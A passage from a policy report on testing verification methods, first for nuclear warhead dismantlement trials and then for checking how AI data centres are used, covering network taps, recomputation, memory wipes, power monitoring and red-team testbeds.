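With the template method, the instrument records the radiation pattern of a reference warhead and compares the pattern of every later object with it. A fake then has to reproduce the whole pattern instead of passing a few thresholds. But if the reference is a fake, every copy of it will pass. Inspectors could reduce this risk by picking several references at random from missiles on duty. Even if a tenth of those missiles carried fakes, the chance of picking five fakes out of five would be one in 100,000.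 The inspectors would then have to guard the chosen warheads until they reached the measuring room.

The reference must also be representative of its type. Warheads of one design differ slightly, and their radiation changes as the plutonium ages. The tolerance for a match must be loose enough to accept genuine warheads despite these differences, but tight enough to reject good fakes. Setting it properly requires measuring many real warheads, which is a good argument for field tests. However, only the owner can easily make these measurements, and the owner may prefer a loose tolerance.

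Sandia built an attribute system and an identification system for measuring warheads. According to Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, the laboratory developed the attribute system in 1999 for START III and tested it that year at the Pantex plant in Texas. The United States and Russia never concluded START III.

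### A box that shows one light

International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors have good instruments for measuring plutonium and know how to check them for tampering. But as *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* explains, this equipment would reveal classified information if inspectors used it on weapon parts. Engineers therefore put an information barrier between the detector and the inspectors. Inside the barrier, a computer compares the readings with the agreed attributes or the template. The inspectors see only a yes or no, such as a green or red light.

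The barrier has to keep the host's secrets in and also convince the inspectors that the light depends on what is in the container. These aims conflict because a host that supplies the barrier could make the light turn green every time, while inspectors who supply it could hide a recorder inside. Building several identical barriers helps. If there are ten, the inspectors can choose one at random to use and another to take apart. They would catch a host that had rigged all ten, provided they could recognise the tampering. A host that had rigged only one would have a one in ten chance that the inspectors used it.

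### One real pit at Los Alamos

On 16 August 2000, Russian officials watched the six-attribute system measure a real pit at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* reports that the system confirmed the declared characteristics without releasing classified information.

The staff first measured two unclassified samples with the system in its open mode. One was an uneven arrangement of plutonium plates with a high share of plutonium-240, and the other was 1.5 kg of plutonium oxide. Between them, they should have failed the tests for isotopic ratio, symmetry and oxide, so the visitors could see whether the system could reject a sample. The staff then switched to secure mode and measured the pit. At the Russians' choice, they then measured the oxide again in secure mode to show that the answers stayed the same. They also demonstrated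 that the system shut down if someone tried to breach the barrier.

The demonstration used real weapons material, but nobody presented a false pit. A single successful measurement is also weak evidence of reliability, since on its own it cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 95 per cent. The developers could draw on laboratory measurements of other plutonium. The Russians had less evidence, because they could not independently check that the object was a pit.

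The Russian side knew something about the design. *Gamma Ray Measurement Information Barriers for the FMTT Demonstration System* describes the gamma-ray part as the second use of an approach that American experts had developed with Russian representatives. Helping to design a machine probably gives people more reason to trust it than watching it work for a day.

Some of those representatives came from the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002. The three parties wanted the agency to inspect material that the two countries no longer needed for weapons, including plutonium still in classified shapes. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) had contributors from American weapons laboratories, the agency and Russian institutes. Engineers had demonstrated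 an attribute system to officials from all three parties in June 1999. The demonstration did not include a host trying to cheat, and the agency never used such equipment to inspect weapon parts in either country's stores.

### The bomb with no plutonium

Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire any. When the two countries began joint research on warhead dismantlement in 2007, they therefore used a surrogate instead of a real warhead. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) calls the project the first attempt by a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state to work together in this field.

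They also swapped roles, with Norway playing "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling its last ten bombs, and British experts playing inspectors from non-nuclear "Luvania". After a preliminary visit in December 2008, the inspectors returned in June 2009 and spent several days following one mock bomb through a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. The UK government (2012) lists the Norwegian location among the precautions against spreading weapons knowledge. Another precaution was to base the mock bomb on cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that can't be used as bomb fuel.

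The hosts took away phones and watches, issued numbered notepads and read the notes before returning them. They supplied all the equipment for the high-security area, and their own staff took the measurements. The inspectors relied on seals and cameras to make sure nobody switched the containers. They also had the rooms swept for hidden radiation sources before and after the dismantlement. These sweeps took a lot of time.

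The two countries had each built a working prototype of a jointly designed information barrier. Inspectors could ask the host to replace any module before use and then examine the one removed. But the exercise did not include checks on whether the host had tampered with the equipment it supplied, so it could not have revealed equipment rigged to show a green light. The exercise tested the chain of custody more realistically than it tested the measurement.

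Later exercises dealt mainly with people and procedures. In 2010 Britain played the role of Torland and hosted a preliminary visit that focused more on how safety and security rules affect inspectors. From 2013 the partners also worked with King's College London on student exercises to study what makes inspectors confident. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports six of these, with participants from universities in six countries, including Russia and the United States.

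### What a surrogate leaves out

Cobalt-60 emits two strong gamma rays that are easy to recognise and pass through a container fairly well. Plutonium's pattern is much more complicated, and many of its useful gamma rays are weaker and easier to block. A program's success at finding cobalt is therefore little evidence of *d*, the chance of recognising a false warhead. But the sweeps, seals and notepads work in much the same way whatever is in the container.

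Using a surrogate also makes secrecy too easy. A leak through the barrier in Norway would have revealed nothing about a weapon, so no security officer had to decide whether to accept that risk. In 1967, some secrets escaped through tools, dust and empty containers, which a barrier around a detector does not protect.

The United States and Britain can hold more realistic trials together because a 1958 agreement lets them exchange classified weapons information. The US Department of Energy (2017) says their joint programme progressed to "increasingly realistic warhead dismantlement exercises". But trials between allies who may share weapon secrets do not closely represent inspections between states that have to hide them from each other. Even so, FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that an American–British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily people could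 lose confidence in the process.

A country can measure its own warheads in private without exposing anything to foreigners. It would learn how well the instrument performs, but the results would probably be classified, so a rival would have to take them on trust. A joint test would give the rival direct evidence, but any fault in the information barrier could irreversibly reveal a real secret. It therefore makes sense to practise procedures on surrogates and test the instrument on one's own warheads before inviting a rival, although the joint test would still carry that risk.

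### Looking for nothing at Menzingen

Inspectors can avoid much of the secrecy problem if they only have to confirm that no warheads are present. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes a trial of this approach by UNIDIR and its partners. The trial assumed an agreement to move shorter-range nuclear weapons away from the bases that house their aircraft and missiles. Such weapons are hard to limit by counting launchers because most of the launchers can also carry conventional weapons.

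The inspection took place on 8 March 2023 at a former Swiss air defence base with 32 bunkers. Six people played inspectors, six played hosts and six observed. The inspectors walked around the site and found several structures missing from the hosts' diagram, including a guard station and a building near the bunkers that the hosts refused to open. The hosts also kept them out of other buildings that the diagram marked as unsuitable for storing weapons. The refusals were scripted, but they exposed a weakness in the rules, which let the host decide which buildings could be inspected. Podvig concluded that inspectors should have the right to inspect every building, with sensitive equipment covered.

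The organisers also tried to watch the base from space during the 44 hours between the inspection notice and the inspectors' planned arrival. They approached six commercial satellite companies, but only two could take suitable pictures in that time. Clouds had spoiled an earlier attempt to get a sharp picture. A radar satellite detected what may have been a moving vehicle near a building whose status the inspectors later challenged.

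For the radiation measurements, the organisers put sources in two of four bunkers and did not tell the inspectors which ones. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, 2023) gives the results.

| Contents of the container | Radiation measured | Counts | Alarm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californium-252 | Neutrons | 4,485 | 28 | Correct alarm |
| Nothing | Neutrons | 45 | 28 | False alarm |
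| Depleted uranium | Gamma rays | 1,744 | 52 | Correct alarm |
| Nothing | Gamma rays, plutonium range | 130 above background | 146 | Correct, but close to a false alarm |

The sources were reasonable surrogates for weapons material, none of which was present. The californium emitted about as many neutrons as 1.5 kg of weapon-grade plutonium would. The depleted uranium contained as much uranium-238, the isotope the gamma detector is designed to detect, as 11 to 12 kg of weapon-grade uranium. The two correct alarms were easy to achieve because nobody had shielded the sources.

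The empty containers were more informative. One set off a false neutron alarm, which required a reading four standard deviations above the background. Chance alone would produce such a reading about once in 30,000 measurements if the counts were normally distributed, and more often with counts this low, but this one was caused by neutrons leaking in from the californium next door. The inspectors could not move the container out of the bunker, so they had measured the background outside and missed the leak.

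This false alarm was partly an artefact, since a host keeping the agreement would not normally have a strong neutron source next door. The gamma result is more worrying because it could happen at any site. The team had measured the background with the detector facing a wall, but during the inspection it faced the doors. The difference between the two directions was probably enough to bring an empty container close to an alarm. Lepowsky and his colleagues had tested the equipment in the laboratory but found this problem only in the field.

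The team also described a way to cheat but did not try it. A host could hide a radiation source nearby while the inspectors measured the background, which would raise the alarm threshold. To conceal the californium, the host would have had to raise the background from about 13 counts to more than 4,200, and any inspector with an earlier reading would notice. But if shielding had cut the signal from a weapon to 100 counts, a background of 67 would have been enough, and an inspector might attribute that fivefold increase to the site. This supports Podvig's main lesson from the experiment, that inspections need reliable baselines.

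### Proving compliance without a partner

In *Verification Without a Treaty*, published by UNIDIR in 2025, Patton and Podvig propose a form of verification that a state could carry out alone. In "demonstrative verification," as they call it, the state announces a commitment, publishes a detailed procedure for proving that it complies, and follows the procedure in a way that outsiders can check with commercial satellites or other public tools. Patton and Podvig say this cannot replace verification under a treaty. They outline three field experiments.

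The first experiment concerns missile silos. In the example, a state with 300 silos promises to keep missiles in no more than 100. It makes a secret list of 200 empty silos and publishes a coded fingerprint of each entry, which keeps the entry secret but prevents the state from changing it later. Every six months, random numbers from a public source determine which two entries the state reveals, and outsiders check them against the fingerprints. The state then opens one of the two silos for outsiders to view by satellite or live video. The experiment would test whether outsiders can confirm the location of an empty, disused or imitation silo and see that it holds no missile.

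Some of the scheme's weaknesses can be found without a field test. Suppose the state secretly keeps 150 missiles in its silos, so that only 150 are empty. If it completes the list with 50 loaded silos, each demonstration has a 25 per cent chance of landing on one, and ten demonstrations have a 94 per cent chance. To avoid this risk, it could instead list 50 of the empty silos twice. The scheme guards against this by having the state reveal two entries, but the paper acknowledges that the chance of finding a duplicate is small, and it is only about 0.25 per cent each time. If the state issued a new list for every demonstration, as the procedure allows, the chance of exposing the duplicates over ten years would be only about 5 per cent. Making it keep the same list for ten years would raise the chance to about 80 per cent, but then it could hardly move missiles between silos.

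Timing is a better subject for a trial. The silo is chosen one day ahead, which the authors consider too late to remove a missile. Yet they estimate that removing the warheads would take at least several hours and removing the missile several more, which could fit into a day. A timed trial with a crew at a real silo could show whether one day is enough.

In the second experiment, researchers would place metal reflectors, shipping containers and barrels in an open field, as if to block the doors of a warhead store. A radar satellite would take an image of them. The researchers would then move some of the objects, put them back and order another image to see whether analysts could detect the disturbance. The experiment needs no warheads or secret site, and it includes an attempt at evasion, so it could produce useful evidence cheaply.

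The third experiment is about satellites that might look threatening. A company would publish the orbit of one of its satellites, and independent observers would use the data to try to find it. This would test whether outsiders can check an operator's published data, although accurate orbital data does not prove that a satellite is harmless.

### Ready for a treaty, or busy without one

By April 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces had expired with nothing to replace it. Supporters can argue that this makes the trials more important, because the methods and skills have to be maintained. Mayhew and colleagues warn that future negotiators may be less capable if talks stay frozen for long. The INF Treaty shows how late preparation can cause delays, since Sandia needed a year to finish a fairly simple neutron detector. An information barrier that both sides trust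 would probably take longer.

Sceptics can answer that agreement failed for reasons other than missing technology. When the United States and Russia discussed a freeze on all their warheads in 2020, Moscow called the proposed American verification measures unacceptably intrusive. Governments have also relaxed secrecy when they wanted to. In 1989 the Soviet Union let American scientists measure a real warhead on a cruiser in the Black Sea without an information barrier. Research can also serve as a substitute for disarmament. Britain and Norway presented their work to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference as a contribution to the disarmament that the treaty obliges its parties to pursue. The subtitle of FIIA's *The Disarmament Laboratory* (2019), a Finnish working paper on British verification research, is "substance and performance", which fits this criticism.

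The sceptics are probably right about why there is no treaty. That doesn't mean the trials were wasted, though their value varied a great deal. The Menzingen trial exposed faults in the inspection rules and the background measurements, and negotiators could use both findings. Another test that ends with a green light for a piece of cobalt would add very little. The largest remaining gap is the lack of a test on real warheads in a working depot, with a rival's inspectors present and a red team trying to fool them. Researchers cannot arrange one themselves, because two governments would first have to accept the risk to their secrets.

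## Checking how AI data centres are used

A large data centre is easy to see, but it looks much the same from outside whatever its computers are doing. The owner can use the same AI chips for training, which adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, or for inference, in which a finished model answers requests. An agreement to slow AI development might limit training but not inference. Its inspectors would then need to know how the chips had been used, much as chemical inspectors who find a reactor need to know what went through it. Finding out would require examining customers' messages and company secrets, which the host will want to protect almost as carefully as a warhead design.

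### Claims that inspectors would have to check

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, lists three claims a host might have to prove about a cluster (a group of linked computers): that it ran only inference, that it served a particular model which had passed certain tests, and that a training run followed agreed code and data. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a harder case, in which the United States and China must declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation.

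| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| This cluster ran only inference | Complete records of its work, with a sample run again | Training hidden among the requests |
| This cluster served a model that had passed certain tests | Recorded answers that the approved model reproduces | A different or altered model |
| This training run followed the agreed code and data | Stretches of the run that inspectors can repeat | Extra data or a changed method |
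| No training run above the limit went undeclared | All of the above, and a count of the country's AI chips | A run on computers that nobody declared |

Inspectors cannot settle the last claim by visiting declared clusters alone.

### From a declaration to a second calculation

Amodo Design is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It combines network taps, which record the traffic entering or leaving a cluster, with recomputation, which reruns a sample of declared AI work to check that it gives the recorded result.

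Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every wire that carries information between an AI cluster and the outside world. The operator declares what the cluster did, including which model handled which request and with what settings, while the taps compute a hash of each piece of traffic. A hash is a short string of digits that anyone with the data can derive again. Nobody can work back from the hash to the data, or in practice find different data with the same hash. The inspectors receive only the hashes, so they learn nothing about the content, but the host can't rewrite its records without creating a mismatch.

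Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the host must feed the original data for each one into a checking computer inside the data centre. This computer checks that the data match the hash, runs the declared model on the recorded request and compares the new answer with the recorded one. It flags any difference too large to be normal numerical noise, and the inspectors ask the host to explain it.

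The choice of who supplies the checking computer creates the same dilemma as the information barrier for warheads. If the inspectors supply it, the host will worry about leaks. A very slow outgoing link would help protect large secrets. At 1,000 bits a second, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years to leak. But a one-page description of a new training method would take less than a minute. If the host supplies the computer, the inspectors can check that the recorded inputs lead to the recorded outputs, but they cannot be sure which program ran.

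A perfect match also doesn't show that the declared program was inference, because a host could accurately record a training program but label it as inference. To prevent this, the parties could agree on a list of approved programs and models, or limit the data and computing that any single task may use. Answering a request takes only the fixed model, the request and a little computing, while each training step also needs the current state of the whole training run, which can fill ten terabytes or more for a very large model.

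### How well recomputation exposes a false record

Even when operators are honest, an AI model can give different answers to the same request, whether it runs on different computers or the same one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same request 1,000 times with its random choices switched off and gave 80 different answers. This happens because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. The order depends on how busy the machine is.

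Their method, whose name is short for "divergence from reference", measures how far a recorded answer departs from what rounding could explain. A model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each candidate token *i* it calculates a score *ℓᵢ*. The software then adds a random number *gᵢ*, multiplied by a setting *T* that controls how varied the answers are, and picks the token with the highest total:

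*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*

The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Inspectors who know the seed can generate the same numbers, so only rounding should separate their totals from the operator's. For every token they calculate

difference = *z*(their token) − *z*(recorded token)

The difference is zero if the two tokens are the same, small if rounding decided between two nearly tied tokens, and large if the recorded token has no innocent explanation. The inspectors combine the differences for many tokens and flag the batch if the result exceeds a threshold they set beforehand from honest runs. Checking is often three to five times as fast as answering, because the inspectors can feed the whole recorded text through the model at once.

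In the researchers' trials, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The method still needs a tolerance, because at a 98 per cent match rate, a rule requiring a perfect match on 300 tokens would flag an honest operator more than 99 times in 100. The researchers also introduced deliberate faults, including 4-bit quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. With 300 tokens, the method ranked a quantised batch as more suspicious than an honest one in over 999 of every 1,000 comparisons. A variant that compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens.

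The method worked less well when the operator and the inspectors used different hardware. For one model, normal differences between two types of Nvidia chip made it harder to detect the smallest fault in the trial, a slightly higher setting of *T*.

A treaty would also need a very low rate of false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues plot detection at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, 3,000 checks of an honest operator would produce about 30 false alarms. Inspectors could follow each alarm with a longer check, which would clear the operator if the alarm was due to chance, but not if it was due to a persistent hardware difference.

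A company might use quantisation to save money. A government with prohibited work to hide could study the threshold and try to stay below it, so these results probably overstate *d*, the chance of recognising a violation, against a serious evader. However, the method may get a lot of ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues mention vendors whose versions of one model were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to a reference on a coarse measure, and a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. Customers and companies have their own reasons to look for such problems, and years of routine checks could give the method the kind of record that satellites had by 1972.

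*Bit-exact* recomputation removes the tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that inspectors can reproduce the output of Nvidia hardware to the last bit, without slowing the operator, if the operator records certain details of each calculation. With most standard software, these include how many requests the machine was handling at once. The result does not cover software that uses floating-point atomic functions, in which the order of additions can vary from run to run. Where it does apply, every difference needs an explanation, so a host cannot use a tolerance to hide violations. But the inspectors must know exactly which hardware and software the host uses, and the host may consider that a secret too.

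### What 3,000 samples can find

Suppose one record in 1,000 is false and the inspectors recompute 3,000 records chosen at random. If they recognise every false record they recompute, the probability that they find at least one is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95 per cent.

| Share of violations | Detection probability if inspectors recognise every false record | If they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
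| 1 record in 100 | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 1 record in 1,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 1 record in 10,000 | 26% | 14% |
| Any amount of work that is not in the records | 0% | 0% |

The required sample hardly depends on the size of the cluster, since 3,000 records are as informative about a billion requests as about a million. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could check enough samples, however much work the operator does. Nobody has to build a full-size system to establish this. Repeated audits also make small violations easier to detect: if a host keeps falsifying one record in 10,000, ten audits of 3,000 records each have a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

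If inspectors give every request the same chance of selection, a host can put most of its prohibited computing into a few very large requests, which the sample will probably miss. Inspectors can avoid this by selecting requests in proportion to the computing time they used.

The zeros in the last row of the table are a bigger problem. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise Plan A, a proposed US–China agreement, say that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. If they are right, the remaining 1 per cent is ten times the share that 3,000 samples are meant to detect, yet no sample would include any of it. The Soviet SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe escaped inspection for the same reason. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an earlier version of the paper on network taps, excludes undeclared computers from its scope.

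A declared cluster can also do work that never appears in its records. Taps capture only the data that crosses the cluster's boundary, so a host might use spare capacity for training and send nothing suspicious out for weeks. Cankaya and colleagues accept that their taps do not directly prevent covert work. Designers therefore want to add other checks. Inspectors could have the cluster's memory erased from time to time, so that hidden training loses its progress, or measure the electricity supply to check for undeclared work.

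### Bench tests of taps and memory wipes

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes an attempt to hash all the traffic on a link that carries 400 gigabits a second. The engineers first tested a 32-core server with data already in its memory, and the fastest hashing method kept up at every packet size. When they sent traffic through a real network card, most methods kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes, a common size, but none did with packets of 512 bytes or less.

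The first test had measured only the hashing. In the second, the server also had to receive and sort the packets, which took up much of its capacity when the packets were small. Someone who relied on the first result would have approved a tap that loses data under some conditions, and an evader might try to create those conditions. Finding the fault took two servers and a cable rather than a working data centre. But a tap of this design would also need something like a full server on every link. Links of 1,600 gigabits a second are already coming into use, and Amodo Design considers them difficult to handle with current hardware.

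The firm's memory test similarly shows the limits of manufacturers' data. To wipe a computer, the verifier sends it a starting value from which it must calculate enough numbers to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows very little time for each reply. A computer that has stored the numbers can reply in time, but one that has kept something else in that space must recalculate the missing numbers, which takes too long.

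In Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, a processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in the one millisecond allowed for a reply. The engineers therefore arranged the numbers so that recalculating any of them would take at least 65,536 hashes, too many to finish in time. This requires the computer to calculate many more numbers than it stores. The first arrangement would have taken about 61 hours to fill 130 gigabytes of memory. Dividing the memory into smaller sections, which the computer could fill in parallel, reduced the time to minutes.

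The engineers ran the procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and wiped an attached disk and over 1,900 of the computer's roughly 2,000 megabytes of memory. They also timed the calculations on a server with H200 chips and used those timings to estimate that wiping one tray of a GB200, a newer Nvidia system, would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks.

The disks were much slower. The test disk's manufacturer advertised a writing speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. At that speed, filling the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system would take about an hour. The disk reached the advertised speed at first but slowed sharply after 12 gigabytes, and writing one terabyte took about 95 minutes. At that rate, 15 terabytes would take about 24 hours.

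The engineers extrapolated the 24 hours from a single disk and did not wipe a rack, although online commenters have described the result as a day to wipe a rack, with more than 100 terabytes left unwiped. If the same storage were spread over eight such disks writing in parallel, the time would fall to about three hours. Amodo Design expects that a minimal operating system would leave no more than about one gigabyte unwiped, although its engineers still have to work out how to fit the drivers for the AI chips into it.

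The firm also had to correct its first published results, because the calculation had left out part of a security requirement. Finding this mistake required checking the mathematics. Timing the wipe more carefully would not have revealed it, since a computer can perform an insecure wipe without any malfunction.

Amodo has also graded the field's readiness. The documentation for *Fides*, an open-source software testbed, summarises the grades for 17 areas of engineering work: four active, six not started, seven not on track and one, memory wiping, uncertain. These add up to 18, so one of the figures must be wrong, but most of the work was behind or had not begun. The areas not on track include the security of the checking computers and ways to confirm that the taps are installed correctly. Work on red-teaming recomputation had not started.

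The demonstration in Fides shows how little some tests can add. A simulated device hides training among its declared work, and each round of sampling has about a 46 per cent chance of exposing it. Over ten rounds, the chance rises to more than 99.7 per cent. The chips' activity is also simulated, so the demonstration confirms that the software follows the sampling formula but does not measure *d* for real equipment.

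### Watching the electricity supply

Training and inference draw electricity in different patterns, and a sensor can record the pattern without reading any data. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply cable of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of declared work, open training and disguised training. He gave the software only the recordings of declared work as examples, and it flagged any activity that looked different from them.

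On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. By the rule of three, this result puts an upper bound of about 1.6 per cent on the miss rate for that disguise on that chip. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, inspectors of a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with its own monitor, would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

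Kimpson compares his method with two earlier ones that learned to recognise AI training from examples. They identified training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy in ordinary conditions. Against some disguises they had not learned, the detection rate fell as low as 48 per cent for the first and 43 per cent for the second, although an additional check raised the first method's rate back to at least 98 per cent. A government that had seen only the ordinary results would have greatly overestimated how well the methods work against an evader.

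Kimpson's own method depends on an honest recording of the declared work, so he also tried corrupting the recording. If the operator ran a modest amount of training while the verifier was making the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work, and the verifier could easily mistake the lack of alarms for compliance.

These results from a single chip are useful, but the model had only 168 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model would be about 6,000 times as large. Kimpson also did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector. Small trials can probably test some of this, since a red team needs access to the detector more than it needs a large cluster.

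### Sixteen chips and an independent red team

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes something closer to a field test. The company is fitting verification equipment to two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute whose clusters run real workloads. Over 18 months, it wants to test claims about where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded on them.

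The institute directs the red team and chooses its targets, and Lucid does not review the plan in advance. The targets include the equipment's hardware and software, the power readings and the network connections. Before testing begins, both sides agree on how to publish the results, including the failures. This is a good arrangement because Lucid develops some of the technology and would otherwise be judging its own work.

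Lucid has also set acceptance targets:

- It should estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent.
- It should detect an unauthorised move of the chips.
- It should detect network traffic above approved limits.
- It should fix every serious security flaw found in the tests.

The US Congress set no such targets when it ordered trials of biological inspections in 1999. Lucid's targets could still be more precise, as they do not specify how many attempts the system must detect or how many false alarms are acceptable. The target for security flaws depends on how hard the red team looks, because a weak red team would find few flaws to fix. The power estimate is useful only as a supplement, because one chip in sixteen is about 6 per cent of the total, and an error of 10 per cent could hide all of that chip's work.

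Lucid Computing itself writes that "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack". It says nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the system can't verify anything about undeclared computers. Installing the taps may be particularly difficult. With two servers, a few people can inspect every cable in an afternoon. In a large data centre, a single untapped cable could defeat the scheme, and inspectors would have to find it among very many legitimate ones. Inspectors could best practise that search in large data centres.

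### The case that verification is feasible

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that many international AI agreements could be verified without speculative technology, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Some agreements could use existing hardware, while others would need major investment in new equipment. Its conclusions are less optimistic for detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons, because of severe political obstacles. It also argues that research now would reduce the cost of later agreements and the security concerns about them.

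Other researchers have used the literature and interviews with experts to identify six largely independent approaches that states could eventually use together. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If the approaches were fully independent and each had an even chance of exposing a violation, the chance that all six would miss it would be one in 64. But if the violation took place at an undeclared site, the three that depend on equipment at the site would not help, and the chance of missing it would rise to one in eight. The researchers caution that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

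A government can use this kind of analysis to decide whether an agreement is worth exploring and which equipment to develop, but the analysis can't supply the error rates the government would rely on. The Oxford report calls for further research, so it is better evidence for starting negotiations than for skipping tests.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from an earlier stage, with a draft design. The author invites critics to find its faults, hoping it will improve through "red-teaming on the drawing board" before anyone red-teams it in a laboratory. This order is sensible because criticism on paper takes few resources and can expose problems such as undeclared computers or an error in the mathematics of a memory wipe. It would not have revealed that a disk slows down after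 12 gigabytes. The author also says the system must be tested to identify common false alarms and their causes, so the criticism on paper is meant to prepare for trials.

### Testing before positions harden

Daley wants governments to test verification methods together before they commit to treaty positions. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which tested seismic data exchange before the test ban talks, but calls it an imperfect model because it took two decades and could rely on existing arms control institutions. For AI, he proposes short cycles of testing that the participants can revise. The tests could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones, and would measure what a system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

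Daley includes leaks because better monitoring can also make spying easier. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could analyse stored reports again with better software years later. A host that fears this will release less data, which gives the other side more doubt and a reason to demand more access. Daley thinks opponents of an agreement will exploit that doubt, as they did with doubts about muffled nuclear explosions. He therefore wants demands for more access to rest on tested evidence. Tests can't determine how much doubt is acceptable, but they can make it harder to reopen a technical question each time an agreement is near.

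Daley and Lucid differ on how much to publish. Lucid has promised to publish its results whatever they are. Daley would publish some work, but for sensitive tests he would have a trusted panel protect the methods and release only its conclusions and the range of uncertainty. Publishing everything lets outsiders check the work and helps other engineers avoid the same faults, but it also helps evaders if a fault can't be fixed. Lucid's policy seems right for flaws that a software update can fix, provided the fix comes before publication. For a weakness in the basic design, a rival government may have to decide whether to trust a panel's summary, a difficulty that classified warhead measurements also raise.

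### The case for agreeing first

AI hardware may change faster than anyone can test verification equipment for it. Lucid's project is due to last 18 months and uses H100 chips, although newer generations are already in service. Amodo's engineers aimed for links of 400 gigabits a second while the industry was moving to links four times as fast. Governments that insist on a complete test for each generation may never be ready to sign, while the technology they want to limit keeps advancing.

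States could begin with simple measures, such as counting chips, metering electricity and admitting inspectors, and improve the technical methods later. Taps and current probes suit this approach because engineers can add them to existing data centres, whereas changing a chip's design takes years. The treaty would need a standing commission, like the INF Treaty's, to revise the technical rules.

Agreeing before the verification methods had been tested was workable for the INF Treaty partly because a missile stays where it is while officials argue. A trained AI model, however, is easy to copy. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden training run only after it has finished gives inspectors information but no warning. Agreeing first is therefore more reasonable for an exchange of declarations, where a missed run leaves each side about as well informed as it would be without an agreement.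 It is much riskier for a strict ban if one hidden run could give the cheater a lasting advantage.

Governments could also sign an agreement first and delay its strictest limits until the equipment has passed agreed tests. This would give engineers access to real data centres, which they may not get without an agreement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows the danger of making a whole agreement wait for a condition that may never be met. The parties would therefore need to set a date by which they either accept the test results or switch to simpler checks.

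### Whether governments are preparing tests

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo Design. The letter matters for testing because these companies control many of the data centres where realistic trials would have to take place. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that industry and CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, form a consortium to prototype and deploy verification technology.

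After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither tests verification. A government can report an incident without letting anyone check its computers, so a working channel would be only weak evidence that the two countries could agree on inspections.

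The two countries could still use the dialogue to arrange a joint trial. Secrecy would be easier to manage than with warheads, because much better surrogates are available for AI than the cobalt that Britain and Norway used in place of plutonium. The two sides could rent a cluster in a third country and run a publicly available model on it. Taps, recomputation and power monitors would work much as they would on a secret model of similar design. Each side could take a turn trying to evade the checks. Neither would have to expose its own models or customers' data, but the trial would not show whether either would accept the same equipment in a data centre that holds such models or data.

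## AI reporting, audits and chip location rules

Governments that wanted an AI agreement could build on rules they already apply at home. Three American states have passed laws that make large AI developers report on their own safety work, and one of them, Illinois, will also require outside audits. Congress is close to passing a law on checking the location of exported AI chips. Lawmakers wrote these rules for companies and smugglers, and a rival government would be much harder to police. Lawmakers also set deadlines for audits and chip checks with little evidence of how well either would work.

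### What developers report about themselves

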